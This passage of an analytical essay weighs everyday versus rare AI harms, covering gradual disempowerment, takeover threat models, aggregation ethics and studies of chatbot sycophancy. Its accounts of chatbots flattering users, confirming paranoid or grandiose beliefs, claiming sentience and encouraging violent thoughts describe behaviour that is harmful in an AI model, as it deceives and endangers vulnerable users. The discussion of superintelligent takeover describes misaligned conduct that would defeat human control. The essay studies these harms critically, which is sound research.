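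In Rose's examples, one person's illness does not make the next person's worse, so the total harm is the sum of the individual cases. Some harms from AI may instead make each other worse, and the total could then be far greater than that sum.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple human civilization. The *decisive* hypothesis is that this happens through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

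The decisive path requires a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours and infrastructure so connected that the system can reach everything that matters. It also requires that nothing slows the system down. In Kasirzadeh's example, each gain in computing power helps the system acquire more.

The accumulative path does not require a superintelligence, but more things have to go wrong together. Many different AI systems must cause local damage. That damage must spread from one part of society to another, make other problems worse, and weaken society's ability to correct itself.

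Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, governments are too divided to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived the same blackout if fake content, surveillance and job losses had not already weakened it.

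This scenario supports focusing on everyday use less than it first appears to. Everyday use causes some of the weakness it describes, but rare and hostile acts cause much of the rest. The scenario includes small laboratories engineering pathogens and criminals with AI-powered networks of hijacked devices, and the final blow is a deliberate attack.

The scenario also makes it harder to say what "most of the harm" means. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 1% a year, and an attack leads to collapse 1% of the time in a resilient society but 20% of the time in a weakened one. The weakened society's annual risk of collapse is 0.2%. Restoring its resilience would remove 95% of that risk, and preventing the attacks would remove all of it. These shares add up to 195% because a collapse that needs both causes is counted under each. The sum for expected harm therefore doesn't show how to divide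 such a case between common and rare situations.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect damage to spread farther, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. She also addresses the complaint that her model is too complex to predict anything, answering that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. She leaves open which early warnings would show that society was near a critical threshold.

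Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires neither an attack nor a malfunction. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. Labor's share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and even a dictator needs people willing to serve in the police.

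Suppose AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on having employees review every decision would lose business to one that doesn't. As companies replaced workers, wages would fall, and people's spending would have less influence on what the economy produces. Governments would get more of their tax revenue from AI profits, so they would depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can be less responsive to the public.

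Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and distributing the money could make matters worse, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation. People might remain rich for a long time while losing control over where their society was going. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

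In this account, harm can occur even when every AI system does exactly what its user asked. A purchasing department delegates its orders to an AI system, which handles them well, and a ministry does the same with its paperwork. The formula for expected harm multiplies by the probability that a model behaves badly, so it would give zero in these cases. Better answers would not reduce the harm, since they would give people more reason to delegate.

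The argument requires four conditions to hold at once. AI has to surpass people, not just assist them, at nearly everything that makes them useful to institutions. Those who hold back from using it have to lose out to competitors. The pressures in the economy, culture and government have to reinforce each other, and the loss has to become permanent before people act together to stop it. The everyday use that matters here is mostly delegation by businesses and governments, and individual requests, such as asking an assistant for a recipe, contribute little.

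Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would stay so passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that both accounts include feedback that increases the danger but omit feedback that would limit it, such as organized opposition. How people interpret a technology also changes what happens. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever the state of its finances. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will take away people's power could produce protests, strikes and new laws long before AI could do so.

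Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might still fail, because they would be losing the economic power they need in order to resist. But Jedlička is right that neither account says how strong the opposition would have to be to succeed. Conflict is not necessarily reassuring either, since he thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from society's reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI. Neither everyday use nor rare malfunction describes that cause of harm well.

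The speed of adoption also matters. People who regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, expect its economic effects to take decades, because organizations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Slow adoption would give people more time to resist or adapt, although Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a slow loss of influence is easier to overlook.

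### Whether harm has to be measurable

Another argument for attending to everyday use is that researchers can study it. They can measure how often an assistant flatters people, change the model and measure again, which they can't do with a catastrophe that has never happened.

Probability estimates for such a catastrophe also have little basis. There is no set of similar past events to count, as an insurer can count car crashes, and no accepted model of the process to calculate from, as a poker player can calculate odds from the cards in the deck. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

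Those who see AI as a normal technology also distinguish speculative risks, which more research could settle, from other uncertain risks. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, its path was already fixed and the uncertainty came from their measurements, so more observations could show whether it would hit. Advocates of this view call catastrophic misalignment speculative in the same sense, because research might show that there is no risk of an advanced AI system causing a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions. The risk of nuclear war is different, because further study is unlikely to show how events will unfold.

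"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the erosion of trust matter far more than catastrophes. This is a narrower claim than "most AI harm comes from everyday conversations". The paper blames people and organizations that use AI to advance their own interests, which includes plenty of deliberate exploitation. It also supports early warning systems and stronger defenses against catastrophes, which would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

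A speculative risk can still be large. Astronomers had good reason to keep tracking the asteroid, even though its 2% was speculative too. If there is a one in ten chance that an AI danger is real, its expected harm is a tenth of what it would be if the danger were certainly real, which may still be a lot.

Some scholars of technology policy want regulators to start with the harm people suffer and trace its causes, rather than start with a model's dangerous abilities and imagine what might follow. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Chatbot developers trained models to withhold forbidden content, but some users came to harm in long conversations, where that training can lose its effect. The scholars point out that carmakers have to allow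 for the "ordinary abuse" that drivers predictably inflict on their cars.

This is good advice about where to look for remedies, and it makes developers pay attention to how people use their products. But it does not show which harms are largest. The same scholars also apply their method to fake sexual images of real women, which are a deliberate misuse, so studying harms that have already happened does not always point to ordinary use.

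Measuring failures is also easier than measuring harm. To illustrate one definition of risk, Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1% chance of incorrect medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. This assumes that all incorrect advice leads to a claim. If only one error in 1,000 did, the expected cost would be $5, even though the error rate would be the same.

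The biggest difficulty is that researchers can measure only some everyday harms. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on physical damage, partly because it is visible and relatively easy to quantify. The paper proposes adding psychological harm to AI safety assessments, because methods for identifying and analyzing it have improved. However, it advises against adding systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms, which it says would present "intractable practical challenges" at every stage of a risk assessment.

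Fearnley and colleagues do not dismiss systemic harms, but they would leave them to the broader field of AI ethics. Their advice reveals a conflict between two arguments for focusing on everyday use. A wrong answer about a painkiller is measurable and usually has limited effects, whereas the gradual loss of human influence could be as bad as any sudden disaster, and nobody knows how to measure it well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some indicators, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but acknowledge that researchers often have no outside standard for judging how well a society still serves its people.

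Anyone who dismisses a superintelligent takeover as speculative should be equally doubtful about gradual disempowerment, which has never happened either. The measurability argument is strongest when a developer is planning the next year's work and can choose between a known improvement and a guess. It is much weaker as a guide to which problem is larger.

### Do many small harms add up to one grave one?

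Even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about the total harm. Suppose an assistant wastes an hour for each of 500 million people and, in a rare failure, kills one person. If we added up the harms, the wasted hours would far outweigh the death, which many people find absurd.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tested this intuition with an imagined accident at a television station. Heavy equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting would not make his injury worse, but he would stay in agony. Scanlon concluded that the staff should free him at once, no matter how many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and adding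 more viewers does not make any viewer's complaint stronger.

If Scanlon is right, a large part of everyday harm may never outweigh a single grave injury. But his argument does not apply to Rose's arithmetic, which compares serious harms with other serious harms. The 50,000 hospital cases in the earlier example came from people whose individual risk was small, but they are still serious for those who have them, as are the 10,000 cases in the high-risk group.

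Alastair Norcross, another philosopher, defends adding up even trivial harms. He argues that letting one person die can be right if it spares enough other people a mild headache. His argument uses a sequence of outcomes that starts with one death. In the next, many people each lose both legs, then a much larger number each lose one, and so on through broken arms and sprained ankles to an enormous number of mild headaches. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, the headaches are worse than the death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either say which step fails or deny that the comparisons carry over.

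Norcross also points out that people already accept such trades. A lower highway speed limit would save lives each year, yet most people don't think a government does wrong by allowing somewhat faster driving for convenience. One reply is that drivers share the benefit and the risk, whereas Jones bears all the pain and the viewers get all the pleasure. Users of an AI assistant are usually more like the drivers, though a terrorist with an assistant's help could poison someone who has never used it.

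Alex Voorhoeve takes a position in between, on which we may add up claims only if they are *relevant*, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many people who would each lose a leg can outweigh one person who would die, but no number of people with headaches can. Headaches might still count against a sprained ankle. This view fits most people's intuitions well, but it means that whether we count a minor injury can depend on whether somebody else's life is at stake, which most theories of choice rule out. It also needs a line between relevant and irrelevant claims, and people will draw it in different places.

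Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an imperceptible amount. Once all the torturers have pressed their buttons, every victim is in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible.

An assistant's flattery might work similarly. One compliment probably changes nothing, but several a day for years could leave someone unable to judge their own work. That person would have a serious complaint of their own, so Scanlon would have no reason to discount the harm. Scanlon's objection applies to small losses that fall on different people and stay small for each. It would not apply to gradual disempowerment either, since people would suffer a very large loss together.

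The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a developer can prevent only one of three harms this year, and one death counts as much as 200,000 wasted hours, roughly the waking hours in 34 years.

| Harm in one year (invented) | Add up everything | Add up only relevant claims | Count deaths in large accidents tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million people each lose an hour | 500 million hours (worst) | Does not count against a death (least bad) | 500 million hours (second) |
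| 2,000 people die in separate incidents | 400 million hours (second) | 2,000 deaths (worst) | 400 million hours (least bad) |
| 1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people | 200 million hours (least bad) | 1,000 expected deaths (second) | 2 billion hours (worst) |

Each rule prioritizes a different harm. Full aggregation prioritizes the everyday nuisance. Voorhoeve's rule gives the nuisance no weight and prioritizes the separate deaths. The last rule prioritizes the accident, although the accident kills fewer people on average than the separate incidents.

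Some governments give large accidents extra weight. Under the Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, for instance, an accident that kills ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely. If regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths, ten times less likely would be enough. A defender might say that a disaster on that scale also destroys families, hospitals and institutions that help people recover. A critic could reply that the calculation should then include those losses directly, and that each death matters equally, however many people die at once.

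Limited aggregation can also give the opposite answer if we judge people's claims before anyone knows who will be hurt. Suppose the 2,000 deaths fall at random among the 500 million users. Each user then faces a 1 in 250,000 risk of death, which on this scale is equivalent to losing 0.8 hours. If the accident could kill anyone among 8 billion people, each person's risk is 1 in 4 million, or 0.05 hours. In both cases, the certain loss of an hour is now the strongest claim, so preventing it comes first again. The deaths are treated as small risks to many people, as in Rose's paradox. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such policies by the risks people face beforehand or by the losses some of them eventually suffer.

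Better data could correct every number in the table's first column and show whether flattery accumulates or how often an accident leads to wider collapse. It could not settle whether the viewers' pleasure should count against Jones's pain, or whether 100,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number spread across years. The ranking under full aggregation also depends on how many hours a death counts for. If a death counted for 250,000 hours instead of 200,000, the wasted hours and the separate deaths would tie for worst, and at any higher figure the developer should prevent the deaths first.

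## The case that grave harm is rare but arises in ordinary conversations

Some people take a third view of where harm concentrates. They think grave harm falls on few users but grows out of conversations about everyday subjects such as marriage, illness or religion. These conversations are often long, and the users were often already struggling. On this view, the typical victim is the man who complains about his family while sliding into a paranoid episode. He doesn't fit either of the other cases well, because he asks for nothing unusual but suffers a grave harm that few users share.

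If this is right, records of real use should contain a small number of alarming conversations, and personal topics should be heavily over-represented among them. Researchers would need a very large sample to find enough of these conversations to study.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, their term for when a person ends up holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature against their convictions, or draft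 a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly rated disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it.

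Software analyzed the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. For moderate or severe ratings, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as an expression of regret. Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group for the researchers.

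The instructions for rating distorted beliefs include examples of each level. If a user with headaches fears a brain tumor, and Claude explains that headaches have many causes and recommends a doctor, the rating is "none". Leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected is mild. Telling a user who hears clicks from the television that a neighbor could "absolutely" be spying through it is moderate. A severe case might be 50 messages in which Claude encourages a user's belief in a global pedophile ring. For value judgments, asking Claude "tell me if I'm a good person" suggests a moderate rating, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance suggests a severe one. For actions, the scale runs from asking Claude whether to send a message now, to letting it make decisions in many areas of life.

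The frequencies below combine the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

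At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases are about 22 times as common, so severe ones do more expected harm overall only if they are, on average, more than 22 times as bad. That is easy to believe when the mild case is a wrong statistic and the severe one is a delusion, but the ratings do not measure how much anyone suffered.

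In the summaries of severe cases, one group of users took technical glitches, social media posts and events at work as proof that someone was stalking them. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude assured other users that they really were prophets or divine beings. Many cases were more mundane. Claude declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, or wrote romantic messages word for word and told the user to wait three or four hours before sending them.

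The AI distorted beliefs most often by flattering users and agreeing with them, and it rarely made things up. Users mostly asked for the confirmation they got and then built on it, so most of these conversations became more extreme as they went on. Conversations about right and wrong, or about what to do next, tended to stay at the same level.

Roughly one in ten of the conversations rated moderate or severe for beliefs showed signs of actual distortion, as did one in fifty of those rated moderate or severe for actions. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

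The study can't show whether such cases do more harm than rare misuse. The screening model also discarded conversations in which the user had malicious intent, because an assistant should not empower someone to do harm. A request for help making a nerve agent would not appear in any of these figures.

### Where the alarming conversations come from

Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of these were rated moderate or severe. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8% according to Sharma and colleagues and nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart. The number of conversations rated moderate or severe in each topic depends on both its rate and its share of use, so the table multiplies the two. It uses the figures from Anthropic's chart, with 1% as an upper limit for rates below that.

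| Topic | Share of all conversations | Share of these rated moderate or severe | Such conversations per 1,000 of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 40% | Near 0% | Fewer than 4 |
| Education and career | 38% | Under 1% | Fewer than 4 |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% | About 3 |
| Relationships and lifestyle | Under 8% | 9.5% | Fewer than 8 |
| Society and culture | Under 8% | 6.2% | Fewer than 5 |
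| Healthcare and wellness | Under 8% | 5.6% | Fewer than 5 |
| Legal and government | Under 8% | 3% | Fewer than 3 |

Across all topics, between 9 and 19 conversations in 1,000 received such a rating, depending on how often one conversation had more than one kind of distortion. The rows of the table do not add up to this total, because a conversation about a divorce settlement can count under both relationships and law.

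Suppose relationships made up 5% of use and software 40%, and that 8% of relationship conversations and 0.1% of software conversations were alarming. Of every 1,000 conversations on all topics, 4 would be alarming ones about relationships and 0.4 would be alarming ones about software. This supports the view that the danger lies in personal topics. But business and finance supply about 3 per 1,000 despite a low rate, because people ask about them so often. A developer that worked only on the three topics with the highest rates could miss a good share of the alarming conversations.

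Signs of actual distortion were more concentrated in a few topics. In Anthropic's chart, they appear in about 0.65% of conversations about society and culture, 0.57% of those about relationships and 0.34% of those about health, but in less than about 0.1% of those about any other topic.

These ratings measure a particular kind of influence on a person, which programmers rarely invite. If Claude introduced a flaw into a hospital's software, the conversation would probably count as harmless. Anthropic let three outside research groups study its usage data from April and May 2026. One of them, at Stanford, found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote. Ordinary mistakes in work conversations could therefore cause a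 lot of harm even though the rate of disempowerment in them is low.

### Vulnerable people and long conversations

About 1 conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200 and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. In about 1 in 3,900, users treated Claude as a supreme authority, and some addressed it as "Master". These factors are not in themselves failures by the model, since a person in a crisis may get excellent help. But as each became more severe, both the potential for distortion and the signs of actual distortion generally became more common.

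Part of this relationship may come from the method, because one model rated both the user's state and the danger of the conversation from the same transcript. If a user describes a vast conspiracy and Claude agrees, the user's message is evidence for both ratings.

Vulnerable people can have a higher rate of alarming conversations and still account for a minority of them, as in Rose's example of mothers' ages. About 2% of conversations had moderate or severe signs of vulnerability. For these to make up half of all alarming conversations, their rate would have to be about 47 times that of the rest.

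*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports of harm from chatbots that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through its website. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners and friends wrote the rest. People had used the chatbots for ordinary reasons, most often companionship (20%), creative work or leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%). Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Over half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, about a sixth mentioned a lost job, and a few described a suicide.

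Over half of the victims may well have had an earlier mental illness, although only 32.4% of the reports mentioned one. Among people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those writing about somebody else, whose questionnaire didn't ask about it. The 32.4% figure combines both groups, so it is weak evidence against the idea that the victims were already vulnerable. Even so, 45% of the people writing about themselves mentioned no diagnosis, so a safeguard that relied on a known history of illness would probably miss many of them. People can also be vulnerable without a diagnosis, for example after a bereavement.

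Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, which led Morrin and colleagues to suggest that risk may develop over sustained use. That is plausible, but the reports include no comparison group, and many people have used a chatbot for a year without coming to harm.

Most of the harms with a reported date began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to draw on users' earlier chats. If the update was responsible, a change in the model's behavior toward all users gravely harmed a few of them. Morrin and colleagues point out that growing use of chatbots could explain the pattern just as well. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report a harm, so the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

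*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked 560 of the labels by hand. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them.

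Conversations usually went on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues note that affection may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may become more affectionate. They also suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer. The 80% figure is harder to interpret because nobody applied the same labels to the conversations of people who came to no harm, who may receive almost as much flattery.

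*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots using real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief over many messages. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. Most earlier tests judged a chatbot's answer to a single message, which can miss a problem that develops over a long exchange. If grave harm is rare but arises in ordinary conversations, this gap in testing matters a great deal, because each reply may look acceptable by itself.

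### Users often approve

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 500,000 of these conversations. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. They did so less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, but still more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

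Developers may not hear about some common failures, and so may not fix them, because users don't always object to harmful answers. A user who would complain about a wrong sum may be grateful when a chatbot tells him that his colleagues are plotting against him. Training a model to earn thumbs-up ratings could make these conversations more likely, even if no one intended it.

Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry using a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. So this preference model did not discourage the behavior, though it also did not reward it as raw user ratings might.

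Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward personal subjects cannot fully explain it. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so that fewer people rated conversations because of them and personal conversations made up more of the sample.

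### Counting people, conversations or messages

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week and how many messages contain such signs.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

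These are counts of people in distress, not of people harmed by ChatGPT. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some probably received good advice. Nobody can calculate the expected harm without also knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly and how severe the resulting harm is. The three rows also overlap, since one person can show several signs. OpenAI cautions that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable.

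The share of users is larger than the share of messages here, because one worrying message is enough to count a user for the whole week. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a week, and one person is suicidal and mentions it in 20 messages. Then 0.1% of users are at risk, but only 0.02% of messages show it. The share of users is more useful for planning help for people, while the share of messages is more useful for estimating how many messages a safety system must catch. OpenAI's suicide figures are especially hard to compare with each other, because the message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

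The length of time matters too. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, 0.15% a week would also be 0.15% a year. If a fresh 0.15% of users, chosen at random, showed them each week, the share affected at least once in a year would be

1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 ≈ 7.5%

With 800 million users, the number of people affected over a year must lie between 1.2 million, if the same people are in distress every week, and about 60 million, if they are different people each week. If each episode lasted four weeks, for example, about 2% of users would be affected over the year. A weekly percentage alone therefore does not show whether grave distress is confined to a small group or affects many users at some point.

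The Claude study has the same uncertainty because it examined each conversation separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has ten conversations a week. If severe potential to distort beliefs occurred at random in 0.076% of conversations, about a third of users would experience it at least once in a year. If the same share of conversations came only from people who experienced it in half of their conversations, about 0.15% of users would be affected. The third view requires something closer to the second pattern, and only a study that followed the same people over time could confirm it.

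### Looking for rare cases with an imperfect classifier

Software that searches for something rare can produce mostly false alarms even if it is very accurate. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier detects 90% of the dangerous conversations and clears 99.9% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Counting every flag as a dangerous conversation would overstate their number about elevenfold.

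OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Clinicians don't always agree with each other either. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable.

In the Claude study, only the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening step could receive a severe rating, which limits the number of false alarms. About 1,140 of them, or 1%, received one for beliefs. But if Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly gave a severe rating to one screened conversation in 100, those errors alone would account for nearly all of the 1,140.

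To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and the four risk factors. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This shows that the ratings are meaningful, but the test is too small to settle how common severe cases are. If the model wrongly rated 1% of conversations as severe, a sample of 50 would still have a 60% chance of containing no such error. One-level errors also matter, because if one in ten of the roughly 6,000 moderate cases of belief distortion were wrongly rated severe, they would make up more than half of the severe category.

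Anthropic also says that the tool its researchers use for such studies gives results that depend on how a question is worded, and that mistakes are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested their questions on conversations that users had shared by submitting ratings, which helps, but they caution against treating the results as precise estimates.

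The researchers also argue that their figures for actual distortion, 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, are probably too low. People may regret following Claude's advice a month later without returning to say so, or may never find out that a belief they adopted is false. When the researchers tested the screening model, it also missed about 12% of the conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

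These are good reasons to think that the study missed cases, but its count could still be too high if it includes enough false alarms. Suppose half of the roughly 720 conversations flagged for signs of distorted beliefs are false alarms, leaving 360 real cases. The true number would be 1,080 if the software found a third of all real cases, but only 540 if it found two-thirds. The published figure is a lower bound only if the share of flags that are correct is at least as large as the share of real cases that the software finds.

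Sharma and colleagues could fairly reply that a single transcript reveals only a small share of real cases, so the condition is easy to meet. They also argue that if their classifier were prone to false alarms, it would have produced many during their search for examples, but they checked only a handful of confirmed cases. Their lower bound is therefore plausible but not established. It also concerns people who adopted a belief or took an action, and does not show how many would have done so without Claude.

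## Whether ordinary use causes measurable harm

Usage logs can't show what people would have done without an AI system, but randomized experiments can estimate it. If researchers randomly assign people to a flattering or a blunt assistant, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between them afterward probably comes from the assistant. Several of the experiments on flattery and medical advice found effects on ordinary people with everyday problems. But a change in someone's questionnaire answers is not necessarily a harm, and an assistant that does worse than one alternative may do better than another.

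### Flattery after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approve of a user's actions. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault in a quarrel, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that this behavior, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

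The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. The models' rate would be about 58% if that increase is relative, or about 87% if it is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, which supports the percentage-point reading. The rate excludes answers that took no clear side, leaving only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers to requests for advice.

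The Reddit result is harder to interpret. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Each model had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced about the same rate. The 51% alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel described on Reddit, where readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. The table shows how much the approval and disapproval groups differed, on scales from 1 to 7.

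| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Neither a friendlier tone nor the label changed these judgments much. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is closest to ordinary use. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the system again. This fits the high ratings Claude's users gave to conversations with a potential for distortion.

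The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. In one version of the live chat, the AI treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and in the other it treated them as the opposite, according to a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The 1.04-point gap could therefore come from flattery making people more confident, criticism making them less confident, or both. The researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral version is hard to create.

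In the imagined quarrels, Reddit readers had blamed the poster, which gives some reason to think that participants who felt more in the right were mistaken. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, so some participants may have behaved well, and the disapproving system may have pushed them toward an apology they didn't owe.

No one checked whether participants later apologized. The closest measure of behavior was a letter that people wrote to the other person in an imagined quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. That difference is large, but apologizing to an imaginary neighbor has no consequences for the person doing it.

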